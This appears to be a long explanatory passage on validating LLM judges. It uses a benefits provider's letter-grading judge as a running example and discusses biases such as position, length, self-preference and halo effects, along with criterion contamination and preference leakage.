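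In defence of e-rater, they said that in high-stakes exams ETS sends an essay to more human raters if e-rater's grade is far from the first human grade, and usually discards the machine's grade. They also argued that students are unlikely to produce text like BABEL's in an exam. Finally, they had trained a detector that distinguished BABEL essays from genuine ones without error in 41,260 test cases. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human raters had given all but one of those the lowest grade or judged them unscorable.

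Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", since he had built BABEL to expose a flaw and never expected students to use it. Students could still learn its tricks, such as padding an essay and memorising rare words. ETS had some evidence that rare words would not help much. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's grade stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. This is reassuring about small changes, but a determined student could replace more than 5% of the words.

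Perelman also cites gaps between groups that ETS's own researchers had reported. Compared with human raters on one GRE task, e-rater graded essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average and essays by African American test takers lower. The ETS researchers suggested that some Chinese students had memorised passages, which human raters may have marked down as off topic. An agreement figure for all test takers combined could not have revealed these differences.

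Agreement statistics did not settle whether Australia should use machine marking for its national writing test. *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* concluded from weighted kappas, correlations and similar figures that a program called PEG was equivalent to human readers on all ten of the test's criteria. The authorities had planned to introduce machine marking fully by 2020, but postponed it indefinitely after public criticism. Agreement remains a standard measure elsewhere. For example, the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its metrics for the state's school tests.

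A leading language model would almost certainly recognise a BABEL essay as nonsense, so e-rater's failure is poor evidence of how well today's judge models read. The weakness in the agreement studies applies more readily to these models. If nearly all of the 200 letters that both the editor and the judge model graded are well written and correct, high agreement on them doesn't show how the judge model will grade a letter that is well written but wrong.

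The benefits provider's file also compares poorly with the GRE because it contains no human grades. On the GRE, a trained person graded every essay alongside e-rater, and a second person stepped in when the two disagreed.

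## What judge models respond to other than the quality they grade

A judge model's grade can change when the quality has not, because of construct-irrelevant variance, or stay the same when the quality has changed, because the judge lacks sensitivity. Researchers have mostly looked for unwarranted changes, which are easy to test for. They swap the order of two answers, pad one of them or add a false author's name, and check whether the verdict changes. Tests of sensitivity are rarer but matter more to the benefits provider, because a judge could ignore padding and false names and still never respond to a wrong income.

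### Position

When two answers are about equally good, the order in which they appear can decide a pairwise judge's verdict, an effect called position bias. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, picked the answer in the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5 32B did this in only 5 pairs, but in another 21 it picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other.

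Some recent models have almost no position bias. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the wins awarded by Claude Opus 4.6 were within 0.4 percentage points of an even split between the two positions, and those awarded by Gemini 3.1 Pro were within 3.8. But GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4. The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini was off by only 1.3, so a developer can't assume that a more expensive judge is fairer.

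Developers can deal with position bias by judging every pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict changes. The benefits provider's judge reads one letter at a time, so position can't have affected the mean of 4.6. Position may have affected an earlier decision if the provider used a pairwise judge to choose between two versions of the assistant.

### Length, format and noise

Longer answers are often better because they contain more, and a model trained on human preferences may treat length itself as a sign of quality. According to Norman and colleagues, studies from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to length. In their own audit, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which would mean length accounted for at most about 0.01% of the variance.

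This is a large improvement, but the audit used only one rubric, for pairwise comparisons. A raw correlation also doesn't control for quality. If the longer answers in a test set were slightly worse, a judge could prefer length and still show a correlation near zero.

Other studies from 2026 report less uniform results. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of four judge models, all except Skywork. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found none when judges graded exam answers against a rubric that included the official answer. Without a rubric, the judges gave higher grades and disagreed more with one another. Length bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task, so the provider would have to test its own set-up. It could add a polite but empty paragraph to 100 letters and grade them again, perhaps starting with the completeness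 score, since a padded letter can look more complete.

Sloppy or informal writing can also change a judge's verdicts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing noise, social-media fillers or expressions from regional varieties of English to otherwise identical inputs. With informal wording, a Llama judge changed about 12% of its verdicts, while a GPT judge changed about 2%. Newer and larger judges were generally more stable. The assistant's letters are in standard prose, but the judge also reads the tenant's application, so a weaker judge's scores could be less reliable for letters to tenants who write informally.

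### A judge's own outputs

Judge models sometimes favour their own outputs, or those of other models from the same developer. One possible explanation is that they grade familiar text more highly than it deserves. A language model tends to assign a high probability to text like its own, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model.

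A judge model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answer simply because it is right. A weak judge that can't solve a question may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, so a vote for its own wrong answer may reflect incompetence rather than favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by comparing each judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. After this correction, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, but these contained 89.6% of the total self-preference, measured in probability.

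A rubric doesn't necessarily remove a judge's bias toward models from its own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted with rubrics, whereas *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no family bias on exams. The official answer may explain the difference, since it carried nearly all the weight in the exam rubrics. A coherence rubric has no official answer, so the benefits provider should expect less protection against the bias.

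If the assistant and the judge come from the same developer, the bias could raise all 2,000 grades by a similar amount, and nothing in the file would reveal it. Using a judge from another developer would probably help, but *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, whoever built them.

### Claimed authority

Information about an author can influence a judge that is supposed to grade only the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming the author can push verdicts in either direction. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* summarises other experiments in which judges followed false information about the author and never mentioned it in their explanations, so reading the explanations would not have exposed the problem. It is less clear how strongly the leading models of late 2026 respond to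 such labels.

The provider can remove signatures, letterheads and model names before grading. Legal citations are harder to remove because they belong in a decision letter. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o graded judgments that cited nonexistent articles and gave them high marks for their use of legal provisions. The citations' appearance of authority may have raised the marks, though the study didn't test that. People can also deliberately write text that raises the grade without improving the work.

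### Strictness

Judges that rank texts about equally well can still give very different average grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But Llama 3.3 70B's average grade was 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below it. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the grades, so it doesn't reflect this 219-point difference.

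On four sets of English school essays, the gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. On a coherence scale from 1 to 5, the same proportional gap between judge models would be 0.6 to 1.3 points. If the provider had happened to choose the most lenient judge, its letters might average between 3.3 and 4.0 with the strictest. Two versions of the same model can also differ in strictness.

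Averaging repeated grades doesn't correct a judge's strictness, because the judge is strict each time it grades. Calibration helps more. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-graded essays to adjust the model's grades. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of the set, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got about a quarter of the essays wrong. The human grades came from practice websites and also contain errors.

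### Invariance and sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes to describe a judge by two probabilities, invariance (S) and sensitivity (R):

S = P(verdict stays the same), for edits that leave the construct unchanged

R = P(verdict changes), for edits that change the construct

Whether an edit tests R or S depends on the construct the judge is meant to grade. For example, putting a wrong income into a letter and changing the outcome to match tests R for an accuracy judge but S for a coherence judge.

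S, the share of irrelevant edits after which a judge keeps its verdict, and R, the share of relevant edits after which it changes its verdict, do not constrain each other. A judge that gives every letter a 5 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The paper proves that every combination in between is also possible, since S and R concern different edits. For example, a judge that keeps its verdict after 90% of irrelevant edits could react to 20% of the relevant ones, or to 80%.

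For the same reason, no single number can replace the pair. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both of those useless judges. A harmonic mean would give both 0, but it hides other differences. A judge with S = 0.9 and R = 0.5 misses half of the real changes, while one with S = 0.5 and R = 0.9 reacts to half of the irrelevant ones. Both have a harmonic mean of 0.64, but they would present very different problems to a provider looking for wrong decisions.

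Developers can often make a judge better at recognizing equal answers by making it worse at detecting small differences. In a small exploratory test, Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B a stricter prompt. When two answers were equally good, the judge went from naming a winner in 26% of verdicts to 0%. But when one answer was slightly better, the judge went from picking it in 94% of verdicts to 50%, because it declared more ties. A developer who tested only equal answers would have thought the stricter prompt was a clear improvement.

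To compare judges fairly, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* asks each one for a numerical grade, chooses the cut-off between verdicts so that S is at least 0.90, and then compares R.

#### The experiment

The construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A typical claim might be that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Some edits broadened the claim, for example by extending it to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Control edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

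One family of language models wrote the edits, a second checked that the facts had stayed the same, and a third served as judges. Three people decided whether an edited sentence claimed more than its evidence supported, without knowing which sentence had been edited. Their labels matched in 85% of pairwise comparisons.

The human decisions were important. In an earlier version, the checking model also had to agree that an edit had strengthened the claim. It rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more certain. Each time, it acknowledged the change but judged that it didn't matter. A test filtered this way would have contained only the changes that models recognize.

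After the human check, 246 of the 288 meaningful edits and 96 of the 190 control edits remained. These are the average results for seven judges:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | no | 2.9% |
| More formal wording | no | 5.3% |
| Different clause order | no | 8.4% |
| Broader: stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | yes | 44.5% |
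| Broader: extended to a neighbouring field | yes | 44.5% |
| Broader: one observation presented as a general property | yes | 35.8% |
| Broader: wider population | yes | 29.9% |
| More certain: conditions removed | yes | 37.9% |
| More certain: intensifier added | yes | 23.5% |
| More certain: hedge removed | yes | 21.0% |

Overall, the judges almost always ignored changes they should have ignored (S = 0.945), but they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered (R = 0.319). They detected 38.3% of the edits that made a claim broader and 26.2% of those that made it more certain. All seven judges detected a larger share of the broadening edits, although for one of them the difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

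Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted the gap, reasoning that a deleted hedge leaves no word for a judge to notice. That explanation fits the result for hedges but not the other two results for certainty. The judges missed added intensifiers nearly as often as deleted hedges, even though an intensifier is a visible word. Removing a condition leaves nothing visible, but they noticed it more often than two of the four ways of broadening a claim.

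Overstated certainty matters in benefit letters. If the assistant has seen only one payslip and writes "Your income is above the limit" instead of "Your income appears to be above the limit", the tenant has no sign that another payslip might change the decision. Many of these judges would have treated the two sentences alike.

#### Limits of the result

Most of the seven judges were small or cheap models, and their sensitivity ranged widely, from R = 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to R = 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The leading models of late 2026 may be considerably more sensitive. Repeatability was a poor guide to sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade only 41% of the time when it graded an item again, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always repeated its grade but missed 59% of the meaningful changes.

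The value of S excludes length because the annotators could not agree on whether extra detail changed a claim. The paper describes its tests as covering four domains but does not report results for each domain. Its abstract also reports that asking a model to be accurate makes claims narrower but more certain, but the body lists that experiment as not yet done. The results for S and R don't depend on that experiment.

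### One criterion colouring another

The provider files scores for coherence and completeness from the same judge, and a strong showing on one quality can raise the grade for the other. Psychologists call this a halo effect, an old problem with human raters that *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920. One likely cause in a judge model is that it gives all the grades in a single response, so each grade becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one.

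*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge model's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the text under review is the same. The more criteria a rubric lists, the more ways they can interfere with each other, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading.

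Sunkavalli measured halo on the Brazilian essays, which the judges graded for five separate skills, by fitting a many-facet Rasch model and calculating the correlations between the residuals of the five grades. The average correlation was 0.26. It was 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite, so recent models still show the effect to different degrees.

Human raters may show as much halo as model judges. On two sets of English essays that humans and models graded for the same skills, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved because an earlier comparison across different exams had suggested that humans show less. Grading each skill in a separate request lowered the median halo of six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

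A judge's overall grade can also have little to do with its grades for individual criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that predicts the overall grade from the individual ones. The individual grades explained 74% of the variance in the overall grade for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so most of the variance in the DeepSeek model's overall grade came from something outside the stated criteria.

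### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

A high correlation between two grades doesn't prove a halo effect, because the two qualities may really occur together. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to distinguish these two cases. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix.

Suppose the judge grades a set of benefit letters for coherence and for accuracy, and experts do the same. Different experts grade the two qualities, so a halo effect can't link their grades. The set includes letters with deliberate errors, because if nearly every letter were accurate, even a good judge could have a low correlation with the experts. The invented results are:

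| | Judge: coherence | Judge: accuracy | Experts: coherence | Experts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: coherence | (0.92) | | | |
| Judge: accuracy | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Experts: coherence | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.85) | |
| Experts: accuracy | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to assessments of physical strain at work, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. One is that reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the table, as they are here. The others concern the validity coefficients, which are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. The validity coefficient for accuracy is 0.35.

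The correlation between the judge's accuracy grades and the experts' should be high, which would be convergent evidence. But a correlation of 0.35 means that the two sets of grades share only about 12% of their variance (0.35²).

The correlation between the judge's and the experts' grades for the same quality should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities, which would be discriminant evidence. The judge's accuracy grades correlate at 0.50 with the experts' coherence grades, so they are a better guide to how well a letter is organised than to whether it is right. They correlate at 0.80 with the judge's own coherence grades. The experts' grades for the two qualities correlate at only 0.20, so most of that 0.80 probably comes from using the same judge for both. The judge's reliability is 0.90, but it fails as a measure of accuracy.

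Its coherence score does better, with a validity coefficient of 0.60. This is above 0.25 and 0.50 but below 0.80, so the score doesn't meet the strictest criterion either.

Without the experts' grades, the provider would see only the 0.80 and might even file it as the missing proof that coherent letters are accurate. Chehbouni and colleagues treat this kind of mixing of criteria as a problem of discriminant validity.

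### Reported errors counted as hallucinations

A judge model can also follow its instructions and still measure the wrong thing. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues published a preprint about teams of three AI agents that planned trips together. One agent had false information. When every agent could read the others' messages, the hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658, and Rodrigues concluded that errors were spreading through the team.

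*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) has since withdrawn that conclusion. The original runs had not saved the agents' full messages, but messages were available from a later version of the experiment, in which the measured hallucination rate had risen from 0.289 to 0.554. The judge had flagged any statement incompatible with the facts. If an agent wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona, the judge could count the sentence as a hallucination because it mentions a wrong destination, even though the agent was pointing out a colleague's mistake.

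Rodrigues had three models from different developers label 1,832 messages again. For each fact, they recorded whether a message asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, gave the correct value or didn't mention the fact. The change in the rate of flagged errors then splits into two parts:

change in flagged errors = change in asserted errors + change in attributed errors

Sharing messages changed the rate of asserted errors by −0.02 (95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to just above 0) and raised the rate of attributed errors by 0.22. None of the 50 messages from teammates who had seen the wrong destination was labeled as asserting it, and 49 attributed it to someone else.

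A more capable judge would not have solved this problem, because the old rule counted every mention of a wrong value in the messages, and agents who read one another's work naturally mention more of them. When Rodrigues scored the new labels by that rule, sharing messages again appeared to raise the rate, this time by 0.20.

Later trials gave mixed results. In one set, sharing messages lowered the rate of asserted errors if two judges had to agree on each error, but raised it slightly if one judge was enough. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents, the rate of asserted errors fell from 0.156 to 0.018, while the rate of all mentions rose from 0.345 to 0.573. The old rule counted every mention, so it would have made this large improvement look like a serious deterioration. Language models produced all of these labels, and no human has checked them yet.

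The benefits provider could make the same mistake when it tests the assistant with conflicting documents. A good letter might read, "Your employer reported €1,420, but your payslips show €1,240, so we used €1,240." A judge that flags every incorrect income figure could mark this letter down and pass one that used €1,240 without mentioning the conflict. The rubric should tell the judge to check which income the decision relies on.

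## Criterion contamination

The benefits provider could write a stricter rubric, have the judge model check every income against the payslip, and compare its grades with caseworkers' verdicts on the same letters. The verdicts would then be the criterion. But if the caseworkers have seen the model's grades, or if good prose makes both the verdicts and the grades more favorable, the two can agree on most letters even though the model misses most of the errors. Psychologists call this criterion contamination.

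### Origins in personnel selection

Personnel psychologists encountered this problem when they studied whether hiring tests predict job performance. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, gives a typical case. A supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test, and then rates how well the employee makes decisions. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the employee's work, so the test will seem to predict performance even if it doesn't.

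In 1949 Robert Thorndike coined the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete goal of selecting or training someone. Nobody can measure that goal directly, so researchers use approximations such as supervisors' ratings. An approximation is contaminated if it includes something that doesn't belong to the goal, and deficient if it leaves out something that does. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but had put little effort into the criteria they validated them against.

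A criterion can be both contaminated and deficient. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how the US armed forces traditionally validated their aptitude test for recruits against grades in military training. Those grades came largely from written tests. They probably depended more on verbal ability than the jobs did, and they left out practical skills such as handling equipment. Since the aptitude test also measured verbal ability, it could look like a better predictor of job performance than it was.

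Three other problems are easy to confuse with contamination:

| Problem | What is faulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion contamination | the labels | Caseworkers mark a wrong letter as right because it reads well |
| Criterion deficiency | the labels | Caseworkers check the outcome but not the amount |
| Construct-irrelevant variance | the judge's grades | The judge gives polished letters higher grades for accuracy |
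| Test-data leakage | the assistant's training data | The assistant has already seen the 2,000 test applications and the correct decisions |

In machine learning, "contamination" usually means test-data leakage. An assistant that had memorised the test applications would get them right, and caseworkers would correctly label its letters accurate. The provider's only error would be to assume that the assistant would do equally well on new applications.

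An automated judge's bias toward polished writing inflates its agreement with caseworkers only if they share that bias. If they don't, the bias lowers agreement, and the validation study reveals it.

### When raters see the judge's grade

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much a model's suggestions change people's labels. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main experiment, the workers decided which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to each of 200 excerpts. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

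GPT-4's suggestions had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen the suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, but the workers who saw them felt more confident in their answers.

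The workers had no special expertise, and the themes were deliberately open to interpretation. A caseworker comparing €1,240 with a limit of €1,300 would probably defer to a machine less often.

Even moderate deference would distort the provider's study, though. Suppose that 40 of 400 letters are wrong, and that the judge passes 376 letters, including 36 of the wrong ones. Careful caseworkers who haven't seen the judge's verdicts agree with it on 344 letters, or 86%. The disagreements are the 36 wrong letters that it passed and 20 correct letters that it failed. If the caseworkers see the verdicts and defer to the judge on half of each group, agreement rises to 93%. They also record 32 wrong letters instead of 40, so the assistant appears more accurate too.

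Researchers differ a lot in how carefully they guard against criterion contamination. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), raters could not see each other's labels or the judge's. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four people instead rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's judgments of 250 responses were. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 as evidence that the judge is aligned with people, but deciding whether an existing grade is appropriate is a different task from grading the response unaided.

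A study can also start blind and lose some of its independence later. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) labelled 138 responses without reference to the judge's output, then re-examined every disagreement against the response and the rubric. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the resulting labels was 0.91. The review may well have corrected real human errors. But a review that covers only disagreements can't lower agreement, and it misses mistakes that the rater and the judge share. The benefits provider could report the kappa from before such a review and also re-examine a random sample of the letters that drew no disagreement.

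### Answers from a related model

Caseworkers are expensive, so a provider may use another language model to write reference letters or label the assistant's letters. This check is independent only if the models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

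Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key. This tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because the key marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong. In the benefits case, the assistant, the judge and the model that writes the reference letters might all have learned last year's income limit of €1,200. A letter that wrongly refuses a tenant based on that limit would match the reference, and the judge would pass it.

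Using a model from a different vendor helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, they use the formula

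*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in RewardBench's own labels, which would count against every good judge at once. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open-weight model's was only about 0.07, but the small models were right on only about two thirds of the pairs, which makes them poor criteria.

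*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than they agreed with human labels. Its data are not enough to determine why. Shared training may be one reason, but the human raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the rubric.

References written by models can still be useful. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave judges reference answers from GPT-4o. The judges' accuracy generally improved, so the references must have contained correct information that the judges lacked. Average agreement between judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%, though agreement alone could rise because the judges were all copying GPT-4o's mistakes.

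Models are less helpful for finding mistakes in existing labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is meant to be grammatical. Models that had to choose the better sentence agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they found 9% to 20% of the pairs with doubtful labels, while a single person found 47%.

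### Preference leakage

The judge may also be related to the model that produced the assistant's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) give that name to the inflated scores that result. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the trained copies.

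The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the mean is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Li and colleagues calculate this excess for both students in a contest and take the average. These are the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student:

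| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source descended from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal. When GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's student models, the score was close to zero, and every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. But the measure only compares two judges, so a score near zero can also mean that both have the same preferences.

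The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, which suggests that they weren't deliberately favouring them. Style seems to explain much of the effect. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also lower for completeness than for more subjective qualities such as fairness, which is mildly reassuring about the provider's completeness score. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

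Preference leakage raises a system's score, so it is by itself a form of construct-irrelevant variance. It becomes criterion contamination if the labels used to validate the score also come from the judge's model family. For example, a provider might train its assistant on letters from one model, grade the assistant with that model, and validate the grades against reference letters that the model also wrote. The three would agree partly because they share a style.

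Tuning the assistant on the judge's verdicts carries a similar risk. When Li and colleagues trained students on their teachers' choices between pairs of answers, the leakage score was 5.2%, much lower than for training on the teachers' answers. But tuning on verdicts can also affect human labels. The letters acquire whatever features the judge rewards, and if caseworkers like the same features, the judge's grades and the caseworkers' labels both go up without any gain in accuracy.

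### Labels that follow from how an item was made

The provider might create incorrect letters for a test by having a model insert errors into correct ones, then label every edited letter "wrong" and every original "right" without anyone reading them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* calls such labels "provenance-inherited" because they depend on how an item was produced and not on a blind reading of it. The labels can all be correct and still be useless for validation. If the editing model makes each letter slightly longer, a program that only counts words can identify the edited letter in every pair.

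The researchers trained simple programs on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and sequences of characters. On a set with provenance-inherited labels, which some of the same researchers had built, surface features were enough to identify the preferred answer in 99.6% of pairs. The results for public test sets were much lower, but still above the 50% expected by chance:

| Test set | Source of the labels | Correct from surface form alone |
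|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | role in the pair | 54.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 55% to 67% across five public sets. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure.

RewardBench tried to stop judges from scoring well just by picking the longer answer by constraining preferred answers to be no longer than rejected ones. In the released set, the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so length is still a cue, but in the opposite direction, and always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench combines every pair with three levels of style, which makes style a much poorer guide to the right answer.

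A judge that matches RewardBench's labels more than 90% of the time must be using much more than surface form. Some surface cues, such as length, can also be legitimate signs of quality. The paper has not yet measured how much these shortcuts inflate the results of validation studies, but they do change how much evidence a given level of agreement provides. The paper therefore proposes reporting "validation power", which is people's agreement with the labels minus the best agreement that surface features alone can achieve, both corrected for chance. If people reach 0.85 and a surface program reaches 0.80, a judge's score of 0.82 is almost no evidence that it understands the text.

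### A shared taste for polished prose

In these results, MT-Bench's labels are the easiest to predict from surface form, even though they come from people who read the answers and voted on them. The voters may have preferred longer answers. Judge models can pick up such preferences, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the raters' biases.

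An invented example shows how misleading the resulting agreement can be. Let *A* be a letter's accuracy and *S* the polish of its style. Both are standardised, which means that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other. The judge's grade and the caseworkers' label, also standardised, are

judge's grade = 0.3*A* + 0.8*S* + error

caseworkers' label = 0.5*A* + 0.7*S* + error

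The errors are unrelated to each other and to *A* and *S*. Each number in front of a factor is a loading, which in this set-up equals the correlation with that factor. To get the correlation between grade and label, multiply the loadings on each factor and add the results:

(0.3 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71

The judge's correlation of 0.71 with the caseworkers' labels just meets the threshold of 0.70 that testing companies have used for essay-scoring programs. But its correlation with accuracy is only 0.30, and style accounts for 0.56 of the 0.71. Hiring more caseworkers and averaging their labels would make the result look even better, with the correlation rising to 0.83 if no random error remained in the labels.

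The provider could also choose the wrong judge:

| Judge | Loading on accuracy | Loading on style | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current judge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Alternative judge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Perfect judge of accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ranking the judges by agreement with these caseworkers puts the judge that is worst at detecting inaccurate letters first and the perfect judge last. The National Research Council quotes Cronbach's 1971 warning that a faulty criterion can make one predictor look better and another look worse.

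### What each remedy removes

Blinding keeps the judge's grades from influencing the caseworkers' labels. If the caseworkers could see the grades, some of the judge's errors would enter their labels. Suppose this made the two error terms correlate at 0.5. The judge's error has a variance of 1 − 0.3² − 0.8² = 0.27, and the label's has a variance of 0.26, so the shared error would add 0.5 × √(0.27 × 0.26), or about 0.13, and raise the correlation between grades and labels from 0.71 to 0.84. Hiding the grades brings it back to 0.71 but leaves the 0.56 that comes from style, because caseworkers who can't see the grades still read the polished letters.

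Using an independent source for the labels removes mistakes that come from a common model. It can also remove the influence of style if whoever supplies the correct answer never sees the letter, as when caseworkers decide the applications themselves and a script compares their decisions with those in the letters. If the resulting labels load 0.9 on accuracy and 0 on style, their correlation with the judge's grades is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, close to the grades' true correlation with accuracy of 0.30. Someone still has to read the letter to check its reasons, so style could influence that part of the label.

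Style-matched pairs prevent style from affecting the comparison at all. The provider could put every letter into the same template and pair correct letters with wrong ones. With style constant, the correlation between the current judge and the original caseworkers falls to

0.15 / √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.35

where 0.36 and 0.51 are the variances left in the grade and the label. Matching also makes the judge better at its task, because style can no longer distract it. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.50 on the matched letters but still 0.30 on ordinary ones. A provider that uses matched pairs should therefore test the judge on ordinary letters too, with labels from an independent source.

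### When contamination is tolerable

The provider could object that no criterion is pure, and personnel psychologists would agree. Gottfredson (1991) writes in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* that there is generally no ultimate criterion for checking the criteria, and that every measure of job performance has drawbacks. Supervisors' ratings are subjective, for example, and sales figures depend partly on conditions that workers can't control. She quotes a colleague's 1957 verdict on the field: "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully". Caseworkers also make mistakes and disagree about exceptions, so a provider that waited for perfect labels could never validate its scores.

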